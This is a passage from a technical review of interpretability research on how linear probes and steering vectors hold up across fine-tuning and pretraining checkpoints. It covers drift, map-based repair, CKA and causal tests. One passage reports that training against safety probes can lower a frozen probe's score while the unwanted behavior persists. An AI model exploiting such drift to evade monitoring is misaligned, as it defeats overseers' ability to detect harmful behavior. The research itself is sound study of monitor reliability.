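Counting each cell as a separate result overstates the evidence. Merging LoRA hardly changes the computation, and the two LoRA rows have nearly the same failures. The five probes in each group also share most of their training data. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and appears in both models.

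The probes differed almost as much as the updates:

| Probe | Median AUROC before update | Large drops |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance: unsafe prompts or safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% |

Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models directly on handling such information. But the probes that scored lower before fine-tuning also lost more. In the worked example, which assumes normally distributed scores, a probe that starts at 0.848 loses 0.05 after a turn of about 36 degrees, while one that starts at 0.993 needs a turn of about 50 degrees to lose as much. So part of the sevenfold gap could come from the starting scores.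 The refusal-compliance probe held up fairly well even after fine-tuning aimed at refusals, so a stable probe is poor evidence of unchanged behavior.

To test whether the information had survived, Duan refitted the probe in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan then tried label-free maps on a separate grid of 216 cells. In 105, the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and the maps repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or got back above 0.70, but the actual recovery was much better than this lenient standard required. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best maps brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

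This is good evidence that information survives small fine-tuning updates, at least in these two models. It doesn't show that the change was a rotation, because Duan does not specify what class of linear map the repair used.

### Faster drift during continued training

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) reported much faster drift in models that were still training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all three training runs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled activation pairs fully restored their performance.

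Dingeto then tried simpler maps. Maps of rank 1 and rank 4 recovered almost nothing, and a pure rotation recovered about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it took a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64. The experiment appears to use small models trained on made-up stories, whose activations have 256 dimensions, so a rank-64 change involves a quarter of the available directions. Only one of the three pairs compared is two checkpoints from the same run. The other two are networks trained from different random seeds, so "about half" is a weak estimate of how much ordinary drift is rotation.

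Other kinds of training can move directions far less. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), the directions for individual concepts moved by a cosine distance of only 0.018 to 0.033, or about 11 to 15 degrees, over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A turn of that size would lower the AUROC in the worked example from 0.92 to 0.91. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly preserved concept directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning shifted and compressed several of them. This is not a general rule, since Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost considerable accuracy during reinforcement learning on code. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, larger shifts in concept directions also went with larger changes in behavior, so movement is not always harmless relabeling.

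Dingeto's experiments also include cases where the information was lost. One training objective pulled a model's activations toward imperfect reconstructions of themselves, and afterwards even fresh probes lost accuracy. In another experiment, extra training had made certain words easy to read from the activations of Pythia-160M. Dingeto then removed the extra training signal and continued with ordinary text prediction. Before the removal, a probe could identify the word eight positions back, out of 64 candidates, with 99% accuracy. Probes refitted at later snapshots reached only 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model that never had the extra training. No linear map could restore an old probe's accuracy here, because the mapped probe would itself be a linear probe on the new activations.

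When checkpoints are compared without first aligning their activations, it is hard to tell whether a representation has moved or is absent. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features) on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of its labeled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. They describe a Procrustes alignment for their comparison of model sizes but none for their comparison across training. The early concepts may have been missing, or they may have been present in a form that the final autoencoder couldn't detect. The dip is especially hard to interpret as knowledge lost and regained, and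 Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganizing its features.

Drift can also mislead developers who train a model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall because the representation has moved, even though the unwanted behavior continues.

### What a successful map leaves open

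A successful map shows that the information survives and that a linear readout can recover it, but not that the same computation produced it or that the model uses it. If a different attention head now writes the same vector, the map at any later layer will be perfect, but the old probe would work there without a map too. The map also can't detect a change in how the model reads the information after the mapped layer. Dingeto gives an example in which a probe could read the information, but patching the activation that held it barely changed the model's behavior.

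The best reason for caution is that maps also work between networks with no shared history. Dingeto's affine maps restored probes in all six pairs of networks trained from different random seeds, as well as in the three pairs of checkpoints from the same run. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained separately on different languages. Comparing raw activations matched a sentence to its translation 0.2% of the time, and a single rotation raised this to 88.7%. Since a map can work between separately trained networks, two checkpoints connected by one need not share an implementation, and may only have learned the same things about the world.

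A flexible map can also compute some of the old information itself. Suppose the old checkpoint represented whether a prompt was harmful, while the new one represents only which words appear. If words predict harm well in the prompts used for fitting, even a linear map can rebuild the old value from the new word features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, such maps reached near-perfect scores even on networks with random weights, and they also worked on held-out test data. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues suspect a related problem, that a trained map joining the layers of two networks may find a different representation that happens to give similar results.

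Finally, the fitting data determines the map only in directions where its activations vary. Truong and Phan measured this in small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Late in training, the 512-dimensional activations varied noticeably in only 45 to 50 dimensions, and the fit left the rotation arbitrary in the rest. Randomizing the map in those remaining dimensions had no effect on held-out digits, because their activations didn't vary noticeably there either, but it might affect a different kind of input. A map fitted on encyclopedia text could align two checkpoints very well on that text and still be arbitrary along a direction that matters only when a user asks for help with a crime.

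Truong and Phan also found that aligned networks are not interchangeable. After they rotated one network's final classifier into another's coordinates, its outputs differed from the expected ones by about 13%. The remaining differences were consistent enough to identify which of the five networks a classifier came from in all 20 pairings. A probe can therefore score well after mapping even when the networks still differ, so the remaining error is worth reporting.

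### Similarity scores share the blind spot

Many studies compare checkpoints with a single similarity score instead of a map. The usual choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in its current form in 2019. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds where several earlier measures failed. For centered activations, the linear version is

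CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*XᵀY*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖)

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of prompts whose activations have a large dot product at one checkpoint also have a large one at the other. Rotating either activation space doesn't change these dot products, so it doesn't change the score. In the worked example, CKA is exactly 1 at every rotation angle, even as the frozen probe's performance falls from 0.92 to 0.5. In the example where the new checkpoint stores *a* + 2*b*, CKA falls to 0.6, although a linear probe can still recover all the information.

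CKA's insensitivity to rotation is sometimes useful. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks while mixing in stored examples from earlier ones. The networks remained good at the first task while their activations for the same images gradually changed. CKA was much more stable than the individual activations, which indicates that the relations between images were largely preserved.

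A low CKA score can also be misleading. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function but have a CKA close to zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the standard estimate can instead be too high when there are few examples, and how an unbiased version corrects this.

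Researchers disagree about how much any such score reveals about function, and two papers on the question define "function" differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) use it to mean what the network computes, which is the sense that matters when asking whether training has rebuilt a behavior. They show mathematically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations and different functions, or the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses "function" to mean what a decoder could extract from the activations, and proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity in that sense.

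### Controls for a fitted map

To test whether the map depends on pairing activations from the same prompt, one can shuffle the pairs so that each new activation is matched with the old activation of a different prompt. With enough centered data, *XᵀY* then shrinks toward zero and the fitted rotation is close to arbitrary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary rotation leaves the old probe almost perpendicular to the class axis, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. Duan tried both shuffled pairs and random rotations, and both made the stale probes much worse.

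Shuffling needs care. In one of Dingeto's control tests on a different question, moving the activations down by one row still gave a score above chance, because neighboring rows often came from the same document. Moving them by half the dataset fixed the problem. Shuffling only within each class would also be informative. If the map still worked, it would be relying on the class averages alone, which would reintroduce label information unnoticed.

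Held-out prompts guard against ordinary overfitting, and Duan used separate prompts to fit the maps. Prompts of a different kind are a harder test. For a harmfulness probe, one could fit the map on harmless text and test it on harmful requests whose wording gives few signs of harm. But success on held-out data isn't enough when the map is very flexible, as the random networks show.

The remedy is to restrict the map, starting with a rotation, then allowing low-rank changes, then a full affine map, and to report the simplest one that works. A more flexible map isn't always more useful. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, affine maps brought matched activations closer together than rotations did, but they were worse at finding the right translation. The PolyPythias runs also make it possible to fit the same kind of map to a network trained from another seed. If that works equally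 well, the original fit is little evidence of continuity between checkpoints.

Researchers can also test a map by intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* moved steering directions from one model to another and measured their effect on the receiving model. Across several language and image models, directions moved by a rotation had 81% to 92% of the effect of those moved by the best linear map. In some cases, directions moved by either kind of map had only part of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, so a direction may lose some of its effect even when the map between activations is good.

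## When does information that can be read become information the model uses?

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect on the output.

The standard argument comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). If a model uses a property for a task, removing that property from its activations should make it worse at the task. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably wasn't relying on the property at that point, even if a probe can read the property accurately.

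Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier with weights *W* to predict it, then applied a projection *P* chosen so that *WPh* = 0 for every activation *h*, which left that classifier unable to predict the property. They repeated this on the projected activations until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

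Any damage to the activations might hurt a model, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. These are the results at BERT's last layer, on words that BERT could see:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
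| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. BERT may still use them, because the same removal lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points when the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, and removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. The method also removes only linear information, which later layers can sometimes rebuild. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An ablation with no effect is therefore weaker evidence about what the model uses than one that lowers performance.

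### Reading, answering and steering in Pythia

Xun tracked the gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses over the course of training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It uses four families of tasks, each with a designated answer token. One contrasts answer formats, one adds distracting cues, one sets the answer against something the model already tends to output, and one measures interference from a related but wrong pattern.

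Xun took three measurements at each checkpoint. The first was the AUROC of a logistic probe on the residual stream. The second was how much the model's own output revealed about the answer. Xun subtracted the highest logit of any other token from the designated token's logit and computed the AUROC of that margin against the correct label.

The third was the effect of steering. Xun added the probe direction, scaled to length 1, at the layer where the probe read, and recorded the average change *e* in the margin. Random directions of the same length gave a distribution for comparison:

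*z* = (*e* − mean for random directions) / (standard deviation for random directions)

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onward. The other two measures behaved very differently. Each cell below gives the output's AUROC and then the steering score *z*:

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.65 / −1.81 | 0.53 / +1.21 | 0.61 / +0.13 | 0.71 / +0.97 |
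| 2.8B | 0.53 / −2.68 | 0.62 / −0.91 | 0.79 / +0.72 | 0.97 / −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.57 / −1.88 | 0.57 / +0.80 | 0.88 / +0.70 | 0.90 / +0.45 |
| 12B | 0.52 / −0.12 | 0.56 / +2.49 | 0.75 / +1.04 | 0.91 / −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, *z* lay between −2 and 2, so steering along the probe direction was indistinguishable from steering at random. Four of the other five scores were negative, meaning that steering toward the answer made it less likely, and all four came within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth score was positive and reflects the 12B model's brief effect at step 8,000.

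Xun calls this pattern "lagged coupling", in which information becomes readable inside the model before it shows up in the output, and only rarely gives control over the answer. Xun also says that the information reaches the output later in training in larger models, but the numbers fit this only loosely. The 6.9B model was ahead of the 2.8B model by step 16,000, and the 1B model never got past 0.71.

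A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 showed smaller effects in the same direction. Under rules Xun set in advance, a replication on so few sizes could count as "weak" at best. Results were indeterminate for both of the study's main hypotheses, that control over the answer has a single starting point that shifts with model size or training time.

### How much the null result shows

About two of 48 scores should fall outside ±2 by chance. A threshold of about 3.3 would keep the risk of any false alarm across the grid at 5%, and no score reaches it. The 12B model's positive result is therefore weak evidence that steering worked for a period. The early negative scores are harder to dismiss, because all 12 scores from steps 1,000 and 2,000 are below zero. These scores aren't independent, since the models share tasks and training text, but the pattern is worth following up.

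No average effect exceeded 0.016 logits. Xun treats an effect as unresolved if it is smaller than the median effect of a random direction, which was 0.0118 logits in the 2.8B model, 0.0286 in the 6.9B and 0.0328 in the 12B. By that rule, no effect in the two largest models is resolved, including the 12B result at step 8,000. Xun says this of the three largest models, but 0.016 is above the 2.8B model's median. An effect of 0.03 logits would still hardly ever change an answer, so the study does rule out a large effect from a push of this size.

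The size of the push is a more serious problem, because Xun used length 1 throughout. In the 12B model, the activations' typical component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so the same push was about 26 times the natural component at first and less than half of it at the end. The early harm might come from pushing activations far outside their normal range. Xun reports that wherever steering failed, the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which is evidence that the failures weren't simply due to too small a push.

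Xun interprets the growing component as a sign that the model writes the variable more strongly while the readout responds to it less and less. But the component may have grown only because the activations as a whole grew.

The order of events is also less informative than it looks. The probe was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint, so nothing could have come before it. All 11 units that Xun classed as read-first do follow that order, but Xun had selected them for it. The study has no test at step 0. Its tasks contrast answer formats, which a probe might detect from the prompt's wording even in an untrained network, as Maruyama and Pace's probe did for harmfulness.

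### A good direction for reading can be a poor one for writing

In the earlier example, a checkpoint stores *a* + 2*b* on one axis and the noise *b* on another. The best probe has the direction (1, −2)/√5, while the class averages differ only along the first axis.

Suppose the model's later layers read only the first axis. A push of length 1 along the probe direction moves that coordinate by 1/√5, or about 0.45, because most of the push is along the noise axis. A push of the same length along the difference of averages moves it by 1. If the later layers instead subtract 2*b*, as the probe does, the push along the probe direction has √5 times the effect of the other push. Steering with a probe direction therefore tests whether the model's readout resembles the probe, which is narrower than testing whether the model uses the information.

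Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in finished versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They built a family of directions

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹ *Δμ*

where *Δμ* is the difference of averages and *Σ* the covariance within each class. A small *λ* corrects strongly for the noise, as the best probe does, and a very large *λ* gives *Δμ* itself. To compare directions fairly, they chose the strength of each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

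The best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of *Δμ*, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as *Δμ*. In both cases, some other direction in the family steered better than the best probe. In a wider sweep over layers, the best steering directions were closer to *Δμ* than the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 combinations.

These probes were computed by formula, while Xun's were trained by logistic regression, which can give a different direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic regression and the difference of averages gave nearly the same direction in three of four cases, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. The similarity was 0.80 in the fourth case, a concept whose classes overlapped more. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe direction scaled to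 activation length did steer a finished model. The rate of correct answers differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive push, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect.

Choosing a better direction doesn't always make steering work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing an intervention to make answers correct, including the probe's weights, the difference of averages and three trained adapters. None consistently improved success on new questions, although the tests were small. Across 50 behaviors in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between the classes explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering quality.

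Xun's result shows only that adding a logistic probe's direction in Pythia, at the layer where the probe performed best, had almost no effect on these short answers. The models may still have used the information in a way that a different direction or layer would have revealed.

### When steering starts to work

She, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* that steering becomes effective only late in training. They used checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved every 15,000 steps. Because the base model often answered with irrelevant text, they first fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly on dialogue.

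For each of six emotions, the researchers recorded activations for contrasting pairs of scenarios, took the difference within each pair, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They then added this direction to the activations in the ten highest layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the response.

Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger when prompted well before that. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while steering toward sadness, surprise and disgust worked only later and remained weak. On multiple-choice questions, steering along a direction for correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. Xun's early steering also backfired, although the tasks and directions were different.

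Part of the delay may come from the method. She and her colleagues multiplied the direction by 40 at every checkpoint, whatever the size of the activations. The most effective multiplier was about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for another model series, and they suggest that the scale of the activations could explain the difference. The direction was also noisy at early checkpoints, so steering may have failed there because the method hadn't found the right direction. Persona directions in OLMo-3, with strength scaled to activation length, steer the model much earlier in training.

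### A probe compared with the model's own answers

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* avoids the problem of surface cues. OLMo-3-32B reads nine short sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activations on one of them. They then ask the model which sentence they altered. Every set of sentences appears nine times, with a different sentence altered each time, so the answer can't be worked out from the words. The researchers also use a linear probe to try to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the last token, just before the model answers.

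With a vector four times the typical activation length, added at the first layer, the results were:

| Stage | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to read long before the model could report it, and some of it could be read before any training. At step 0 the probe scored 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. In a separate experiment, three randomly initialized networks read a list of sentences without any question about it, and a probe placed 256 tokens after the list identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time. Attention carries the disturbance from the altered sentence forward even when its weights are random. When the researchers blocked attention from that sentence to later tokens, the disturbance at those tokens disappeared completely.

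The probe may have outscored the model's own answers partly because it learned from 288 labeled examples, while the model had none. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model may also have been unable to follow the question, in which case its chance score is weak evidence about whether later layers could use the information. The gap also depends on where the vector is added. When the researchers added it at layer 6 of the released model instead of the first layer, the probe scored 83.1% and the model 37.7%. They chose the first layer partly because the released model answered best there.

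The study doesn't directly test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, a limitation noted in its discussion. Even when the probe's output matches the model's answer, the model may be using a different trace of the disturbance from the one the probe reads.

### Mismatches in both directions

Finished models provide clearer cases of information that a probe can read but the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and a truth probe in the model separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They split the activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to a small change in the feature.

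The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. With rankings made on half the data and tested on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model did use the direction, but the features most closely aligned with it contributed little, partly because a feature can align with the probe and rarely be active. When the researchers selected features by activity as well as alignment, removing 16 of them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

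Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic probe out of their main analysis because its most important features depended on an arbitrary setting. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights replaced most of its top 30 features while training accuracy stayed at 98% or above. Researchers who refit such a probe at every checkpoint could mistake this instability for a change in the model.

The opposite mismatch appears in an image model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. In the middle layers, they copied the activation at object A's position from an image containing A and B into an image containing only A. The answer changed from one to two, even though A was in both images. Probes could recover little about the total count from such positions in those layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90%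 accuracy, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers collect partial information from many positions in the middle of the network and have finished doing so by the end. Because the probe has to predict the full count from one position, it can miss a contribution that matters when combined with others. In a three-object example, copying one object's activation into an image with only that object raised the answer from one to two but never to three. Probe accuracy can therefore underestimate how much the model uses the information, as well as overestimate it, and the layer where the probe is most accurate may be too late to intervene.

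### A minimal protocol

A study of training can guard against most of these problems by giving each checkpoint's probe a matched intervention:

1. **Measure reading and behavior separately.** At every checkpoint, including step 0, record the probe's score, its score with surface cues controlled, and how well the model's own output separates right answers from wrong ones. Applying the model's output layer to earlier activations gives a useful intermediate measure. On geography questions in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered every answer while the output layer recovered 28% at best, and across the study it was the output layer's score that tracked the model's accuracy.

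2. **Steer in more than one direction.** Use the probe direction, the difference of averages, and a direction optimized to change the answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes the optimized direction as a control. If it works on held-out prompts where the other two fail, they were poor directions. If all three fail, adding a vector at that layer may be the wrong kind of intervention. Trying several layers helps to tell.

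3. **Match the size of the push.** Scale it to the typical activation length at each checkpoint, or, like Sadeghi and Becker, compare pushes with equal side effects on neutral text. Early and late checkpoints should each get a range of strengths.

4. **Remove the information and check the removal.** *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness *C*, how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity *S*, how far it leaves other properties alone. Their harmonic mean, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), heavily penalizes an intervention that does nothing, because its completeness is low even though its selectivity is perfect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has already applied these scores to Pythia-70M.

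5. **Patch in natural values.** Replace the activation with one from a matched prompt in which only the property differs. This can reveal use that a linear probe misses, and it keeps the new value within the range the model normally produces.

6. **Report what the test could have detected.** Compare every intervention with random ones of the same size, correct for the number of checkpoints and models, and state the smallest effect the test could distinguish from noise. If that threshold changes during training, steering can seem to appear or disappear when only the precision of the measurement has changed.

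## Does a steering direction taken from one checkpoint work at another?

Applying a probe from one checkpoint to another shows whether information is still represented the same way, while applying a steering direction also shows whether it changes the later model's output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). They sampled 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and added each direction to the checkpoint it came from and to later models.

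### Extracting a direction from a model that can barely write

A base model only continues text, so each prompt is the opening of a passage. The prompt describes a character called Alex, who is malicious in one version and kind in the other, and then begins a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 combinations per trait.

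The direction *v* is the difference of averages described earlier, taken at one layer over the generated tokens. The model writes up to 64 tokens per prompt, and a text passes the filter only if a judge model scores it above 50 out of 100 for both the intended character and coherence.

The same situations appear on both sides, so their topics largely cancel. Anything else that differs between malicious and kindly text, including vocabulary, remains in *v*.

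The filter limits how early the method can find a direction. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model couldn't write coherently enough for any of the four traits. At 8.4 billion, some of its text was coherent but not recognizably evil or humorous. The first usable directions for evil, sycophantic and impolite appeared at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the first for humorous appeared at 21 billion. The representations may form earlier, since these times also depend on when the model learned to write text that passes the judge. Running every checkpoint on the same texts, written by a later model, would avoid this limit, but the direction would then come from each checkpoint reading about the trait rather than expressing it.

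### Scaling the push to the model being steered

To steer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the direction to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ scales the vector to unit length. The factor *μ* is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, so setting *c* = 0.5 adds a vector of half that length.

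Suppose activations have a typical length of 10 at an early checkpoint and 40 at a late one. A fixed push of 5 is half the typical length at the early checkpoint but only an eighth at the late one, so steering might seem to fade even if the trait's representation hadn't changed. Taking *μ* from the checkpoint that supplied the vector would cause the same problem, because a vector from the early checkpoint would push the late model's activations by only 5.

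The researchers kept *c* constant across the OLMo base checkpoints but retuned some settings for Instruct, the final instruction-tuned model. For impoliteness, they steered the base checkpoints at layer 16 with *c* = 0.5. When they steered Instruct with base-model vectors, they used layer 20 and *c* = 0.75. Comparisons between the base checkpoints and Instruct are therefore approximate.

### Early onset and weak early transfer

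The evaluation used ten continuations of each of 20 neutral prompts, none of which described Alex's character. Each cell below gives the rise in the trait score, out of 100, first in the checkpoint the vector came from and then in Instruct. Italics mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Trait | 12.6B tokens | 41.9B | 415B | 2.97T | Final base model | Instruct's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
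| Evil | +9.7 / +0.1 | +11.5 / +0.9 | +15.6 / +2.1 | +17.6 / +4.8 | +16.5 / +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 / +4.7 | +20.9 / +3.2 | +42.5 / +7.2 | +13.6 / +11.1 | +16.2 / +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +16.9 / *+0.8* | +22.5 / *−0.4* | +27.1 / *+1.2* | +25.4 / +6.3 | +38.1 / +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | no vector | *−1.0* / *0.0* | +4.7 / *+0.2* | +8.2 / +1.3 | +5.3 / +1.2 | +8.6 |

The first number in each cell supports an early onset for three traits, though the curves are noisy. Impolite steering worked at every checkpoint from 12.6 billion tokens on. Sycophantic steering had a significant effect at 12.6 billion but not at four of the next six checkpoints. The paper describes evil steering as saturated by about 12 billion tokens, but its effect at that point was only about half the +20.4 measured at 29 billion. Humorous steering had small, intermittent effects until about 3 trillion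 tokens and remained weak afterwards.

Two controls show that these effects don't come from just any disturbance to the model. The researchers steered with random directions, and with vectors built from the same texts after flipping each text's label with probability one half. Across five checkpoints and three random seeds, the effects of both controls stayed near zero, while those of the real vectors were three to ten times larger. Neither control tests whether a vector is specific to its trait; an impolite vector, for example, might also raise the evil score.

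The second number in each cell is much weaker evidence that early vectors steer the finished model. The evil vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised Instruct's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but far too small to matter in practice. Of the earliest vectors, only the sycophantic one had a sizable effect. Impolite vectors had no significant effect on Instruct until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through training.

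Post-training may explain part of this weakness, since it could make Instruct harder to steer toward the trait with any vector. An evil vector taken from the checkpoint at 29 billion tokens raised the score by 11.9 points in the supervised fine-tuned model, but by only 1.4 points in Instruct.

The Apertus-8B replication starts later, because its first checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training. Evil and impolite vectors already steered that checkpoint, while sycophantic vectors first had a significant effect at 630 billion. In Apertus's instruction-tuned model, the impolite vector from 2.1 trillion tokens had an effect of 8.7 points, and the one from 2.9 trillion had an effect of 29.4. For evil, the researchers used *c* = 0.6 with the earliest vectors and 0.3 with the latest, so that curve can't show how transfer changed with the checkpoint the vector came from.

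### The case that the direction persisted

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training refined a direction that formed early, and that post-training kept this direction instead of replacing it.

A steering vector from an early checkpoint can work unchanged in a model trained on trillions more tokens. This is the best evidence that the two models probably share coordinates because one developed from the other. Separately trained networks can often be aligned by a rotation, but their raw coordinates don't match. In the clearest example, from Apertus, a sycophancy vector taken at 210 billion tokens raised the finished base model's score by 16.1 points, compared with 26.3 for a vector taken at 15 trillion tokens and applied at the same strength.

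An older study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found similar transfer over a shorter span. It took a truthfulness vector from halfway through the pretraining of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and added it to AmberChat, the chat model made from Amber. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 reached with AmberChat's own vector.

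The geometry also gives some support. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable OLMo-3 directions and the final pretraining ones is only about 0.3, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The similarity is therefore well above chance, even allowing for real activations varying much more in some dimensions than in others. Noise in the early vectors would also lower the measured similarity.

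Vectors extracted by different methods at a single checkpoint can differ almost as much as vectors from different checkpoints. In the final base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between the three kinds of vector were all below 0.5, yet each kind steered the model significantly on average. A cosine of 0.3 between checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the old representation disappeared.

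Similarity between neighboring checkpoints stayed high throughout, which makes a sudden replacement less likely but doesn't rule out a gradual one. Across the 14 gaps between checkpoints, an evil direction could turn 90 degrees by moving 6.4 degrees at a time, with a cosine of 0.994 at every step. There is good evidence that some orientation in activation space survived, but it doesn't show how much of the original representation the model still uses.

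### What transfer leaves open

Steering can change a model's behavior even along a direction that the model seldom produces itself or doesn't use for the trait. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran a base Llama model on texts written by a version fine-tuned for reasoning, and extracted a backtracking vector from the base model's activations. This vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

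Here the direction existed before fine-tuning but gained its role in backtracking only afterward. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint already had the mechanism. When Ward and colleagues measured the direction in the reasoning model without steering, it was active in many contexts and didn't closely track backtracking. They suggest it is one of several signals that trigger the behavior.

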